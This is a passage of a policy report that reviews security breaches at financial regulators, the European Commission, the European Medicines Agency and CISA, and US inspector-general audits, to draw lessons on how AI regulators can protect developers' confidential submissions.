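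The 150,000 emails came from 103 accounts, an average of about 1,450 per account, or fewer than 70 a month. Senior officials normally receive far more. The intruder may have chosen which messages to open, or may have had access to many of the mailboxes for only part of the time. The OCC wrote in its letter that investigators had identified the messages and attachments "accessed", which fits the first explanation slightly better.

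The emails contained sensitive information about banks' financial condition that examiners used in their work. They may also have contained more dangerous information about banks' security. *Banks limit information sharing with regulator after major breach* (Robertson, Bleiberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that banks regularly give the OCC descriptions of their cybersecurity, assessments of their vulnerabilities and even the contents of National Security Letters, which are secret government demands for information in terrorism and espionage cases. In mid-April 2025 the OCC had not yet told banks whether the stolen emails included any cybersecurity material. A bank in that position has to assume they did and look for intruders who already know its weak points.

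Microsoft's security team noticed the breach and warned the OCC on 11 February 2025 of unusual activity between the service account and staff mailboxes. The agency confirmed the next day that the activity was unauthorised. In its first public notice, the OCC (2025) said it had since analysed all its email logs back to 2022. The agency had therefore been recording at least part of the evidence for the whole 21 months, but it seems nobody had recognised what it showed.

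### How the banks found out

In that first notice, on 26 February, the OCC mentioned "a limited number of affected email accounts" and said there was "no indication of any impact to the financial sector". This gave banks' security teams little reason to act. On 7 April the OCC classified the breach as a "major incident", which legally requires US agencies to notify Congress, and it did so the next day. In the accompanying release (OCC, 2025), its acting head, Rodney Hood, blamed "long-held organizational and structural deficiencies" and promised accountability for "any missed internal findings". Bloomberg published its story the same day.

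Many banks learned of the breach from such press reports, according to Sagalow (2025), who cites the Wall Street Journal. ABA Banking Journal's *OCC issues statement for banks on recent data breach* (2025) reported on 10 April that the OCC had then invited all the institutions it supervises to a call. Hood's letter followed on 14 April, 61 days after the agency had confirmed the intrusion. Banks must tell the OCC about a serious incident within 36 hours of establishing that it has happened. US regulators have since said in a memo that they will tell banks about breaches at the regulators within 72 hours, but Pape (2026), in *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks*, points out that nobody can enforce the memo.

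The OCC had one reasonable excuse for notifying banks late, since sorting through 150,000 emails takes time and an early guess about their contents might have been wrong. But it could have told banks in February that an intruder had accessed the mailboxes of people they wrote to, and that it didn't yet know what the intruder had read. The OCC also seems to have been slow to inform its own staff. According to SIFMA, some examiners still expected banks to submit sensitive data through the usual channels while headquarters was investigating and many banks had already disconnected. The trade associations wanted regulators to collect less data, so they had an interest in making the response look bad, but the OCC's own dates support their complaint about late notice.

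In the letter, the OCC promised to tell each bank if the intruder had accessed information specific to it. It also promised to give banks a list of the email domains that appeared in the stolen messages, so that they could work out what they had sent. This left part of the damage assessment to the banks, which could do it only if they had kept good records of their correspondence. An AI developer that answers a regulator's questions should therefore keep its own list of what it sent, when and to whom.

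Nobody has published an estimate of the harm. The draft letter to Congress said that "demonstrable harm to public confidence" was expected, and Banking Dive and others reported that several large banks had stopped sharing information with the OCC electronically. The intruder's identity was still unknown in April 2025, and officials do not appear to have attributed the breach to anyone since. A security executive quoted by Robertson and colleagues warned that the emails could help criminals attack or extort the banks, but nobody has publicly linked any such attack to the breach.

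On 25 February 2026 a security researcher reported another flaw at the OCC, affecting BankNet, the portal through which banks communicate with the agency, and related systems, including one for transferring large files. The OCC fixed the flaw the next day and suspended the systems. After checking months of logs, it concluded that no data had left its systems and that only the researcher had gained access during the period it examined (OCC, 2026). The outcome was far better than in 2025 because of the agency's policy of inviting researchers to look for flaws and report them.

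It also shows the limits of inspections. After the email breach, the OCC had asked the security firm Mandiant for a thorough review of BankNet and the file-transfer system, and a second firm, CrowdStrike, for a similar one. Either the reviewers missed the flaw or someone introduced it afterwards.

### Stolen earnings news at the SEC

The clearest measurement of loss from a regulator's breach comes from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises the stock market. Listed companies file their reports through its EDGAR system and could first send a test filing to check that the system would accept the real one. Some included their actual, unpublished results in these test filings.

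In a complaint filed in a New Jersey federal court in January 2019, the SEC alleged that a Ukrainian hacker bypassed the login controls of its EDGAR filing system in 2016 and copied test filings from the servers. He had allegedly stolen unpublished press releases from newswire companies before targeting the SEC. Traders in the United States, Ukraine and Russia allegedly used the stolen filings to trade ahead of at least 157 earnings releases between May and October 2016, and made at least $4.1 million.

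According to a parallel criminal indictment, a company uploaded a test filing at 3.32 pm on 19 May 2016, and six minutes later the thieves had a copy on a server in Lithuania. Between 3.42 and 3.59 a trader bought about $2.4 million worth of the company's shares. The company published its results at 4.02, and by the end of the next day the trader had sold the shares for a profit of more than $270,000. Detecting the intruder within a day would have been much faster than in the OCC case, but still too late to protect the company's news.

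SEC staff discovered and repaired the software flaw in October 2016, but the agency didn't connect the intrusion with illegal trading until its enforcement lawyers were investigating the trades. Jay Clayton, then the SEC's chairman, said the commission learned of the possible link in August 2017. He disclosed the breach the next month. The agency later found that the intruder had also obtained the names, birth dates and Social Security numbers of two people.

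The alleged profit averages about $26,000 per earnings release, which is modest for an intrusion into a national regulator. This figure is probably too low, because it covers only trades that investigators could tie to the defendants. The losses fell mostly on investors who happened to be on the other side of the trades. They had no dealings with EDGAR and no way of knowing that its security affected them.

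Investigators could calculate a figure in the SEC case because stock exchanges record the time and price of every trade. No comparable record would exist if a rival developer saved six months of research by reading a stolen description of a training method, though the loss might be much larger. The SEC case is therefore evidence that thieves will exploit a regulator's files for money, but it is a weaker guide to how much an AI regulator's files are worth.

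The theft was also easy to avoid, because a test filing checks the format and invented figures would have worked as well as real ones. An AI authority testing a new submission portal or a data connection with a developer can likewise ask for dummy files until the system is ready.

### The Treasury and its support vendor

In December 2024, intruders reached computers at the US Treasury through BeyondTrust, a company whose service lets technicians repair users' machines remotely. The Treasury told Congress on 30 December that the intruders had stolen a key BeyondTrust used to secure the service. The key let them override the service's protections, connect to staff computers and read unclassified documents. The Treasury blamed a hacking group sponsored by the Chinese state. According to The Stack, the attack affected 17 of BeyondTrust's customers.

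BeyondTrust noticed the problem and told the Treasury on 8 December. The Treasury's letter did not give the date of the intrusion. Murphy and Bleiberg report that the intruders got into the computer of Janet Yellen, then Treasury secretary. SC Media identifies the group as Silk Typhoon and says it targeted the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States and the office that runs US sanctions.

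The committee's files resemble an AI regulator's files more closely than bank account records do. It reviews foreign purchases of American companies for national security risks, and the companies have to describe their technology, customers and owners. A foreign government could use such a file to learn a company's secrets and what the United States considers worth protecting. The Treasury has not published a list of the companies whose documents the intruders read, and no estimate of the damage is public.

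Remote support tools are hard to do without, but they are risky because they must let a technician control a computer in order to repair it. An authority can limit the risk by keeping its most sensitive files on machines that these tools cannot reach, though a technician then has to repair those machines in person.

### File-transfer and email servers abroad

Accellion, an American software company, sold a product for sending files too large for email. The product was about 20 years old when hackers found flaws in it in December 2020 and stole files from many of its customers, including two financial authorities.

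Hackers stole files from the Reserve Bank of New Zealand on 25 December 2020 through file-transfer software made by Accellion. Accellion had released a fix five days earlier, but its email alert system had failed, and the bank heard nothing until 6 January 2021. The bank announced the breach on 10 January. The stolen files contained commercially sensitive information and some personal data. The bank put the cost of its response at about NZ$3.5 million, one of the few such figures any authority has published. This excludes losses to the people whose files were stolen.

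The consulting firm KPMG, which reviewed the incident for the bank, criticised both the bank and Accellion. The bank had relied too heavily on Accellion to warn it of problems. It had also stored and shared files on a product meant only for sending them. If staff had deleted each file once the recipient had it, the hackers would have found much less. Authorities should delete files from a transfer system within days, although they usually think of deletion as something to do when a case closes.

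Hackers reached a server at the Australian Securities and Investments Commission that held documents attached to recent applications for credit licences. The commission learned of the breach on 15 January 2021 and announced it ten days later, saying it had seen no evidence that anyone had opened or downloaded the application forms or attachments. Someone could still have done so if the server's records were incomplete.

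The European Banking Authority, the EU agency that coordinates banking supervision, was among thousands of organisations hit in early 2021 by attacks on Microsoft Exchange, a widely used email server. The attackers used zero-days, flaws that they exploited before Microsoft released fixes on 2 March. On 7 March the authority announced that it had been attacked, took its email offline and warned that the intruders might have obtained personal data. A day later it said it had found no sign that they had extracted data or gone beyond the email servers.

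The authority acknowledged its uncertainty from the start and later revised its assessment downwards, whereas the OCC first gave reassurances that it later had to withdraw. The authority's case also shows that installing every fix on the day of release does not stop an attacker who broke in the week before, so authorities also need to limit what an attacker could find on their servers.

### Employees who took files with them

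The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures Americans' bank deposits and prepares for the failure of large banks. In September 2015 an employee who worked on those preparations resigned abruptly and took copies of parts of several banks' "living wills". These plans for winding up a bank in a crisis describe its structure and weak points in detail. Investigators recovered the material, and in 2018 a federal jury in Brooklyn convicted the former employee of theft.

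The next month another employee left the FDIC's office in Gainesville, Florida, with a portable drive that contained bank records and more than 10,000 Social Security numbers. Monitoring software had recorded the copying, and the agency discovered it about a week later. The agency recovered the drive in December but didn't report the case to Congress as a major incident until February 2016, four months after the discovery, after its inspector general had pressed it to.

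An employee of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which protects customers of banks and lenders, forwarded work emails to a personal account. The bureau learned of this on 14 February 2023, told Congress on 21 March, and confirmed it publicly in April after the Wall Street Journal asked. The emails included records of about 256,000 consumer accounts at one company. They also included confidential supervisory information, which is non-public material from bank supervision, about dozens of other companies. The bureau told the employee to delete the emails, but in April it still had no confirmation that the employee had done so. It said it had no evidence that the information had spread further.

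These employees needed no technical skill, because their jobs gave them access to the files. Limiting who can open a file helps in such cases, as does blocking copying to portable drives and private email accounts, but encryption and strong passwords don't. AI regulators are likely to face the same problem, since they recruit from a small group of specialists whom developers also want to hire.

### What the cases have in common

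| Authority | Way in | Dwell time | Material exposed | Who noticed | When others heard | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCC, 2023–25 | Over-powerful service account | 21 months | About 150,000 emails | Microsoft | Vague notice after two weeks, letter to banks after two months | None measured |
| SEC, 2016 | Flaw in the test-filing system | At least five months | Unpublished earnings | SEC staff | After about 11 months | At least $4.1 million in alleged trading profits |
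| Treasury, 2024 | Key stolen from a support vendor | Not published | Unclassified documents | The vendor | Congress after three weeks | None measured |
| Reserve Bank of New Zealand, 2020 | Flaw in Accellion's product | 12 days until the vendor's warning | Commercial and personal files | The vendor | Four days after the warning | Response cost of about NZ$3.5 million |
| Australian Securities and Investments Commission, 2021 | Flaw in Accellion's product | Not published | Licence application documents | Not published | After ten days | No evidence of downloads |
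| European Banking Authority, 2021 | Zero-days in Microsoft Exchange | Not published | Email server | Not published | Five days after Microsoft's fix | No evidence of theft |
| FDIC, 2015 (Florida case) | Departing employee with a portable drive | About a week until discovery | Bank records, Social Security numbers | The FDIC | Congress after four months | No misuse reported |
| CFPB, 2023 | Employee's personal email | Not published | Consumer records, supervisory information | The CFPB | Congress after five weeks | No misuse reported |

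Most of the losses happened in the systems that staff use to exchange documents, especially email and file transfer. An authority may lose case files even if it keeps them in a well-protected archive, because officials attach them to messages, quote from them and forward them. Lisa Sotto, a cybersecurity lawyer whom Sagalow interviewed, hoped the OCC would have moved certain information to a more secure archive, but said this was extremely difficult to do for everything when people communicate so much by email. It is easier to keep only the most sensitive documents out of email. For an AI regulator, these would include test results on dangerous abilities and developers' answers about their own defences.

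Intruders got in through BeyondTrust and Accellion products, but suppliers also helped uncover breaches. Microsoft detected an intruder at the OCC that the agency had missed, and BeyondTrust alerted the Treasury. A small authority that stopped using outside suppliers would avoid their weaknesses but lose the help of their security teams. It would do better to restrict what each supplier's product can reach and to check for urgent fixes itself. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand had instead waited for an email.

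The OCC's service account had more access than most programs need. If it had been able to open only a few mailboxes, the intruder would have obtained a fraction of the emails. The need-to-know rule in California's SB 53 similarly limits people's access to the information they need.

Late notice of breaches is the most consistent failure among the American agencies. It is also the easiest to correct, because an authority can decide in advance whom to notify and how soon. But even prompt notice would have done little for the companies whose earnings news thieves had already used.

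### The cases that nobody reports

These eight authorities are not a representative sample, because undetected breaches are missing. *Fed watchdog flags gaps in security incident oversight* (Volkova, 2026) reports that the Federal Reserve's inspector general found weaknesses in how the central bank identifies security incidents. An agency with such weaknesses may report fewer breaches than a better-run one because it detects fewer.

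Agencies may also keep quiet about what they find. In 2016 the staff of a congressional committee reported that hackers, probably working for the Chinese government, had broken into FDIC computers, including the chairman's, several times between 2010 and 2013, and that the agency had not properly disclosed the breaches. American cases probably dominate the public record partly because US law requires agencies to tell Congress about major incidents, and Congress and the press then ask questions. The small number of known European cases is therefore poor evidence that European supervisors are safer.

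Some thieves are also easier to detect than others. The EDGAR hackers' customers traded on what they bought, which left investigators a trail, and the FDIC's software checked for employees copying files. A foreign intelligence service that reads a supervisor's email and does nothing visible with it is much harder to find. Campbell (2026), in *Fed officials mishandled sensitive information*, reports another inspector general's finding that the Federal Reserve had failed to keep critical economic information from "foreign adversaries". Foreign intelligence services may also be the thieves who most want an AI regulator's files.

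The table also leaves out successful defences, because an authority seldom publishes a report when its rules on portable drives stop an employee from taking a file or when an intruder gives up at the login page. The cases therefore can't show how often attacks succeed or which defence prevents the most of them. Every case in the table involves a control that failed, but the same control may have stopped many earlier attempts.

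Only the SEC and New Zealand cases produced monetary figures. The SEC figure measures traders' alleged profits, while the New Zealand figure measures the agency's expenses. In the other cases, "no evidence of misuse" may mean that no misuse occurred or that nobody could detect it. For example, a bank that suffers a break-in two years after the OCC breach cannot easily find out whether the attacker had read its examiner's email.

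## Breaches at the European Commission and other technical regulators

The AI Office's staff are employees of the European Commission, which disclosed three cyberattacks on its systems in January, March and October 2026. There is no public report that the intruders reached the AI Office's files. The Commission does not appear to have published where it keeps those files, so outsiders can't judge how close the intruders came. Even so, the attacks are the most direct evidence available about the security of the institution that now collects AI developers' secrets.

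### January: the system that manages staff phones

On 30 January the Commission found traces of an attack on the central system that manages its employees' mobile devices. Organisations use such systems to install apps, enforce security settings and erase lost phones remotely. The intruders may have obtained some employees' names and mobile numbers, the Commission said in a statement reproduced by CDE Almería, a European documentation centre at a Spanish university. The Commission said it had cleaned the system within nine hours and found no compromised devices.

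The nine hours probably run from the discovery, because the Commission didn't say when the intruders had entered. The day before the discovery, the software company Ivanti had warned customers of two critical flaws in its product for managing phones (The Stack, 2026). The Commission has not confirmed a connection. *Rapid detection following intrusion into the European Commission's mobile infrastructure* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, treats the flaws only as a possible explanation, while Martin's *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (2026) counts the attack among breaches involving Ivanti's software. The timing makes Martin's version more likely. If Ivanti's warning prompted the Commission's staff to look, the intruders could have been inside for some time before the warning.

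Zero-day flaws in Ivanti EPMM let intruders into the Dutch Data Protection Authority. They accessed the names, work email addresses and phone numbers of the authority's employees, according to the government's notice to parliament, quoted in *Dutch agencies hit by Ivanti EPMM exploit exposing employee contact data* (Paganini, 2026). The Council for the Judiciary, which supports the Dutch courts, was another victim.

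Of the known victims, the Dutch authority is the closest to an AI regulator, but its role under the AI Act was still limited at the time. The government had named it as one of the public bodies that protect fundamental rights under the Act, and it had coordinated the supervision of algorithms in the Netherlands since 2023. It had also advised the government to make it the market surveillance authority for many high-risk uses of AI. But in January 2026 the Netherlands had not yet passed the law appointing such authorities, and their powers to demand developers' documents did not begin until August. The intruders therefore couldn't have found documents obtained with those powers.

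Paganini warns that attackers can use even a list of names and phone numbers to impersonate colleagues or officials and trick people into giving up their passwords. A caller who knows which official handles a case could pose as that official and ask a developer to resend a document to a new address. The developer can defend itself by calling back on a number it already has, or by accepting such requests only through an agreed channel.

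### March: a poisoned security tool

CERT-EU (2026) gives the best account of any of the Commission's three incidents, based on its investigation of the March theft of data from the Commission's website hosting. The Commission hosts public websites on the europa.eu platform in Amazon's cloud. Its staff used Trivy, an Aqua Security program that scans software for known flaws. A hacking group called TeamPCP had planted malicious code in Trivy, and the Commission received the compromised version through its normal software updates.

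On 19 March the intruders used this code to obtain a secret key to one of the Commission's Amazon accounts. The same day they ran a program that searches for more passwords and keys. They also created a new key and attached it to an existing user to attract less attention, and then explored the account.

The Commission's security centre received its first alerts on 24 March. They pointed to possible misuse of Amazon's programming interfaces, a possible account takeover and an abnormal increase in network traffic. The next day the Commission disabled the keys and informed CERT-EU, as the cybersecurity law for EU institutions requires. It announced the breach on 27 March. On 28 March the extortion group ShinyHunters published the stolen data.

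The data came to 91.7 gigabytes compressed and 340 gigabytes uncompressed. They related to websites of up to 71 clients of the hosting service, of which 42 were internal to the Commission and at least 29 were other EU bodies. CERT-EU found names, usernames and email addresses in the data, as well as 51,992 files connected with outgoing email. Most of these were automatic notifications with little content, but some were "bounce-back" messages, which can include what a member of the public originally wrote.

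The Commission's public description of the loss was too optimistic. Agence Europe's *New cyber attack targeting europa.eu platform* (2026) reports that on 30 March Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the thieves had collected only data "already in the public domain". ShinyHunters had published the files two days earlier, and CERT-EU soon found personal data in them. The OCC had made a similar mistake in its first notice about its email breach.

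The bounce-back messages matter to anyone who submits information through an authority's website. If someone uses a contact form to ask a cautious question about an employer, for instance, a copy could remain on the web server long after an official has answered. CERT-EU did not name the 71 clients, so the public can't tell whether any of the websites belonged to the department that includes the AI Office. But the hosting service runs public websites, and CERT-EU doesn't mention regulatory case files among the stolen data.

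#### Why the damage stopped there

According to Bloomberg Law's *European Commission’s Data Stolen in Hack on AWS Account* (2026), Regnier said the attack had not affected the Commission's internal systems. CERT-EU doesn't explain why. The most likely reason is that the websites ran in Amazon's cloud, separate from the internal network, so a key to the cloud account didn't give access to that network. If the Commission had kept staff email or case files in the same cloud account, the intruders could have copied those too.

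Separation was weaker inside the cloud. The stolen key carried management rights over the Commission's other Amazon accounts, and the intruders could have used it to move into them. CERT-EU has found no sign that they did. The Commission may have cut them off in time, or they may have been satisfied with what they had. A single key that opens several accounts is the same kind of weakness as the OCC's over-powerful service account.

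The Commission noticed the March intrusion after five days, whereas the OCC took 21 months to notice its own. Part of the difference may be luck, because copying hundreds of gigabytes produces conspicuous traffic. A developer's written answers about its defences might fill only a few megabytes, and stealing only those would be much harder to notice. An authority therefore needs alerts about traffic and also about particular files, such as a warning when an account opens a case its owner doesn't work on.

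The Commission breach also complicates the usual advice to install updates promptly, because the attackers got in through an update that the Commission had accepted. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand, by contrast, was breached because it didn't install a fix in time. CERT-EU recommends that organisations tie automated tools to a specific, verified version, check the signatures on updates and give the tools only the permissions they need. Limiting permissions is probably the most useful of these for a regulator, because a tool that holds no valuable keys does little harm however it was compromised. Checking versions takes time that a small authority may not have, and it can delay an urgent repair.

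### October: an attack with an AI tool

On 22 October the Commission detected another attack, and an initial investigation confirmed it four days later, according to Xinhua's *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack in October* (2026). The attackers used a publicly available AI tool that looks for flaws in computer systems and tries to exploit them. ABC News' *A cyberattack using artificial intelligence targeted the EU in October, official says* (2026) reports that the EU had not previously disclosed an attack with such a tool.

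The table combines Martin's list of disrupted services with those in The Brussels Times' *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on internal systems* (2026) and later reports about the data leak.

| System | What it is for | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Sysper | Salaries, leave and timesheets | Staff could not use it for several days |
| MyPMO | Repayment of medical expenses | Disruption |
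| Translation services | Translating documents | Disruption |
| EU Academy | Online courses for people outside the institutions | Thieves took names and email addresses; the Commission closed the site |
| Outlook | Email | Reportedly kept working |
| AI Office files | Information from AI developers | No report that intruders reached them |

The Commission took several applications offline as a precaution, so an outage in this table does not prove that intruders had entered that system. The personnel systems were unavailable or unreliable for about ten days. The Commission had restored most applications by 19 November, when it said it had found no evidence of a breach affecting its staff as a whole.

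The translation services matter most to the security of a regulator's secrets because other departments send them documents. The AI Office deals with national authorities that work in many languages, and translating a report creates another copy to protect. There are no reports that intruders read or copied any text in the translation services. An authority can still avoid the risk by having cleared translators work inside the system that holds the case file.

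The Brussels Times, citing Politico, reports that the Commission's highest internal crisis board met urgently over the incident in early November and that Henna Virkkunen briefed the other commissioners on 18 November. Virkkunen, a Commission vice-president, had earlier explained the questions the Commission put to AI developers about their protection against hacking. Before answering, a developer could reasonably ask the Commission about its own protection.

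#### Who was behind it

Euronews' *China-backed hackers suspected behind EU Commission cyberattack* (2026) reported on 23 November that the Commission suspected a China-backed group and that the attack was still going on. The News International's *China-linked hackers suspected in major EU Commission cyberattack* (2026) retells the Euronews story and adds that it rests on two unnamed sources. According to its summary of the Commission's threat assessment, the attackers were not targeting particular people and seemed to be testing how deeply they could get into the network.

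The published grounds for suspecting China are thin, consisting of the attack's sophistication and the AI tool's Chinese origin. Anyone can download the tool, and Martin reports an FBI warning that both criminals and states use it. Investigators may have better evidence that they have not made public. The News International also describes the January and March attacks as linked to China, which conflicts with CERT-EU's account of the March attack. Officials had not connected the three incidents when Martin wrote on 19 November.

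If the attackers were exploring the network, the AI Office has more reason to worry than if they had wanted salary records, because an intruder who maps a network learns where the valuable files are and may return for them. On 23 November, Regnier declined to say whether the Commission had the campaign under control, ABC News reported. Reports about AI Office files could therefore still emerge, though none has so far.

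#### Who heard about it, and when

The Commission publicly confirmed the attack on 19 November, four weeks after detecting it and only after Politico had published a story. Euronews' *Commission staff angered by lack of communication on cyberattack* (2026) reports that the main civil servants' union criticised senior managers because employees had learned of the breach from the press. Regnier denied that the Commission had concealed anything, saying that it had told the people affected and that publicising defensive measures could make them less effective.

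Regnier's argument is a good reason to keep details of the defence out of the press while intruders may still be active, but a weaker reason to keep quiet about the attack itself. On 4 November, CERT-EU published a warning about the AI tool and said that someone had "highly likely" used it against the bodies CERT-EU protects, without naming the Commission. Other organisations could then prepare for the same attack without learning anything about the Commission's response.

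On 19 November the Commission said it had no evidence of a breach affecting staff "as a whole". Four days later it warned users of the EU Academy that thieves had taken names and email addresses. Both statements can be true, since the academy serves people outside the EU institutions. AI developers are also outsiders, so a reassurance about staff data would not cover their documents. They should ask the AI Office in advance whether, after an intrusion into a shared system, it will notify them before it knows what the intruders took.

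### The European Medicines Agency and the altered leak

The Commission mostly lost contact details, but the European Medicines Agency, which evaluates medicines for the EU, lost documents much more like those that AI developers submit. Companies that want approval for a medicine must give the agency detailed information about how they make and test it, and the agency's reviewers write down their doubts.

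The European Medicines Agency announced a cyberattack on 9 December 2020, while it was evaluating the first COVID-19 vaccines. Pfizer and BioNTech said intruders had accessed documents about their vaccine on one of the agency's servers, and Moderna reported a similar loss a few days later. The agency's investigation found that the breach was confined to a single application and that the intruders had mainly targeted information about COVID-19 medicines and vaccines. The agency has not publicly named a culprit. The Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant* reported in March 2021 that Russian and Chinese spies had each broken into the agency during 2020.

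In January 2021 the agency confirmed that stolen documents were circulating online, including internal emails from November 2020 about evaluating vaccines. It said that the thieves had manipulated some of the correspondence before publishing it, in a way that could damage trust in vaccines. It later explained that the individual emails were genuine, but that the thieves had selected and combined material from different users' mailboxes and added their own titles.

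The genuine emails showed that reviewers had been worried about the quality of Pfizer and BioNTech's commercial production, according to *The BMJ*, a medical journal that had received some of the files. The vaccine works through a molecule called messenger RNA, and the share of intact RNA had fallen from about 78% in clinical trial batches to about 55% in planned commercial batches. The agency raised two major objections with Pfizer. The companies worked on the problem, and the agency recommended approval on 21 December.

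Reviewers are supposed to raise objections like these, and companies to answer them. But a reader who saw only the objections, under a heading that suggested a cover-up, could easily conclude that the agency had approved a vaccine it knew to be defective. The leak therefore cast doubt on the agency's finding, although nobody had altered it or the evidence behind it.

An ordinary theft mainly harms the company whose secrets it exposes. If the thieves alter the documents before leaking them, they also harm the regulator and everyone who relies on its judgement. To prove that a published email is misleading, the regulator may have to publish the surrounding correspondence, which contains more of the company's secrets. If it says only that some of the documents are false, readers won't know which, and they may suspect it of disowning the embarrassing ones even if they don't believe any particular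 lie.

The same could happen with a safety evaluation of an AI model. Suppose the AI Office's evaluators got dangerous instructions from a model in two of 50 attempts, the developer fixed the fault, and the office closed the case. A thief could publish the evaluators' early message reporting the fault without the later ones, or change "two" to "20". The developer might then lose customers over a fault it had already fixed. A developer facing a fine could also point to a doctored email as evidence that officials had prejudged its case.

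A cryptographic commitment would help with some of this. The authority would compute a short code from each important document when staff complete it and deposit the code with an independent body. If someone later published a version with a changed figure, the authority could privately show the original to a judge or a trusted expert, who could check it against the code to confirm that it was the older text.

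The method would have been of limited use to the medicines agency. The codes would have confirmed that the individual emails were genuine, but no code can show that a selection of emails is unfair. A better defence against selective leaks is to publish a clear account of the main objections and how the reviewers resolved them before any theft occurs. The agency publishes assessment reports on the medicines it evaluates. If an AI regulator published nothing about its reasoning, thieves could present their own version of it with no published account to contradict them.

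### Chemical plants' security plans

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is the US agency that helps protect civilian government networks and critical infrastructure. It also ran a programme to keep terrorists from attacking chemical plants or stealing from them. Companies used an online system, the Chemical Security Assessment Tool, to tell the agency which dangerous chemicals they held, where their plants were vulnerable and how they planned to protect them. These plans are closely equivalent to AI developers' accounts of how they protect their models.

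From 23 to 26 January 2024, an intruder had access to an Ivanti device that provided remote access to the system. The intruder installed a small program to control the device from outside and used the program several times over two days. CISA already knew of the danger, because on 19 January it had ordered other civilian agencies to protect themselves against flaws in the same Ivanti product. The breach shows that an agency's expertise does not guarantee the safety of its own systems.

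CISA found no evidence that the intruder had taken any data or moved beyond the Ivanti device. The information in the system was encrypted, and CISA said the intruder's type of access did not extend to the keys. It still warned companies in June 2024 that the intruder might have seen their surveys, vulnerability assessments and security plans, along with personal details of people whom the plants had submitted for checks against a list of suspected terrorists. Encrypting the information and keeping the keys elsewhere probably prevented a much worse outcome.

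CISA was more candid in its warning than the OCC was in its first notice, since it described what the intruder could have reached as well as what investigators could prove, but the warning took about five months. A plant can change passwords in a day, but moving a fence or a storage tank takes far longer, and a company that hears in June has lost months it could have spent on the work. AI developers would have the same problem with defences that are slow to change, such as the layout of a data centre.

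Congress had let the chemical programme's legal basis expire in July 2023, six months before the breach. CISA could no longer require plants to submit or update their plans, but it still had the old ones online. It may have expected Congress to revive the programme, in which case deleting the files would have forced thousands of companies to start again. A sensible compromise would have been to move the files to offline storage until Congress decided. AI regulators will face the same choice whenever a legislature postpones or rewrites their powers, as the EU did in July 2026.

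The agency had also not collected contact addresses for many of the people it had checked, so it asked the plants to pass on the warning. Data minimisation usually reduces the harm from a breach, but an authority needs a way to reach the people whose information it holds.

### Sharing a network with the parent body

The AI Office and most national AI authorities will share at least some computer systems with larger organisations, which normally provide their payroll, phones, email and translation. An AI unit is therefore exposed to the weaknesses of systems it neither chose nor controls. Even if the AI Office stored every developer's documents correctly, an intruder could steal them by taking over the account of an administrator who manages the whole Commission's network.

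A regulator also benefits from its parent body's security resources. The Commission has its own security centre, which raised the alarm in March, and CERT-EU to help with the investigation. A national authority with 30 employees could not afford to monitor its network around the clock. If it left its ministry's network to escape the ministry's weaknesses, its new system might go unmonitored.

It is more practical to share ordinary services and keep case files separate. In March, attackers who stole a key to the European Commission's website hosting did not reach its internal network. In 2020, intruders at the European Medicines Agency reached only one application, though it contained what they wanted. Separation keeps an intruder from spreading, but it doesn't protect the files in the first compartment the intruder enters.

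Developers can test an authority's arrangements by asking whether someone who controlled the phone-management system, the personnel system or the public website could open a case file, either directly or by resetting an official's password. The authority should also be able to say who holds the administrator accounts for the case files and whether those accounts work anywhere else. If the parent body's administrators can open everything, the files are not really separate. The AI unit could hold the encryption keys itself, as long as it also keeps a secure spare, because losing the keys would make its evidence unreadable.

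## Audits of security inside government agencies

Breach records omit intrusions that were never detected or never disclosed. Audits partly make up for this because they examine an agency's defences whether or not anyone has broken in. US law requires such a review of every federal agency each year. Auditors also ask about weaknesses that breach notices seldom mention, such as how many employees can open a company's file but don't need to.

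### How the American reviews work

The yearly reviews follow the Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA). An agency's inspector general, an independent watchdog, carries out the review or hires an accounting firm to do it. The reviewers answer a common set of questions and rate the agency's security programme at one of five levels. At level 1, staff improvise. At level 2, the agency has written procedures but doesn't follow them consistently. At level 3, it follows them consistently. At level 4, it also measures whether the procedures work, and at level 5 it uses those measurements and automation to keep improving. Only levels 4 and 5 count as effective, so an agency that follows all its own procedures can still be rated ineffective.

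The table shows ratings for the fiscal year that ended in September 2025.

| Agency | Company secrets it holds | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | Information about reactors and their protection | Level 4, effective |
| Federal Reserve Board | Examination files on the largest banks | Level 3, not effective |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Companies' filings and investigation files | Level 3, not effective |
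| Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) | Drug makers' applications, through the Food and Drug Administration | Level 3 on core questions, level 1 on supplementary ones; not effective |
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) | Examination files on banks and lenders | Level 2, not effective |

The health department has now failed six years in a row, according to HHS OIG, its office of inspector general. The Federal Reserve Board's failure is new: American Banker's *Watchdog warns of failures in Fed and CFPB security programs* reports that it had reached level 4 in 2024, and that the inspectors criticised its protection of mobile phones and of confidential supervisory information. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation passed in 2024, although RegReport's *FDIC info-security systems ‘effective,’ but improvements recommended* (2024) notes that the auditors found weak controls.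 OPM OIG (2025) found that the government's personnel office, from which hackers stole the records of more than 20 million people about a decade ago, reached only level 2 in 2025.

Small changes in these ratings mean little. Reviewers answered 37 questions in 2024 and 25 in 2025, some of them new, and SEC OIG's *Fiscal Year 2025 Independent Evaluation* (2026) warns against directly comparing levels from one year to the next. A two-level fall explained by specific failures is stronger evidence that security got worse.

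### The CFPB's lost security staff

The CFPB fell from level 4 to level 2 in a single year. The *2025 Audit of the CFPB's Information Security Program* (2025), by the inspector general for both the Federal Reserve and the CFPB, attributes much of the decline to lost staff. About 65 people worked on the bureau's information security at the start of 2025, roughly two-thirds of them contractors. By the end of February, the bureau had lost its contracts for monitoring systems and testing their controls, and contractors made up about a quarter of the remaining staff. These proportions imply that at most 30 people remained.

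The programme that continuously checks the bureau's systems for new weaknesses stopped running for long stretches of the audit, which lasted from April to October. The auditors also found 35 systems without a valid authorisation, a manager's formal decision that a system is safe enough to use. The authorisation had expired for 14 of them. The other 21 had never gone through the process, and officials had instead signed memos accepting the risk without any documented analysis of it.

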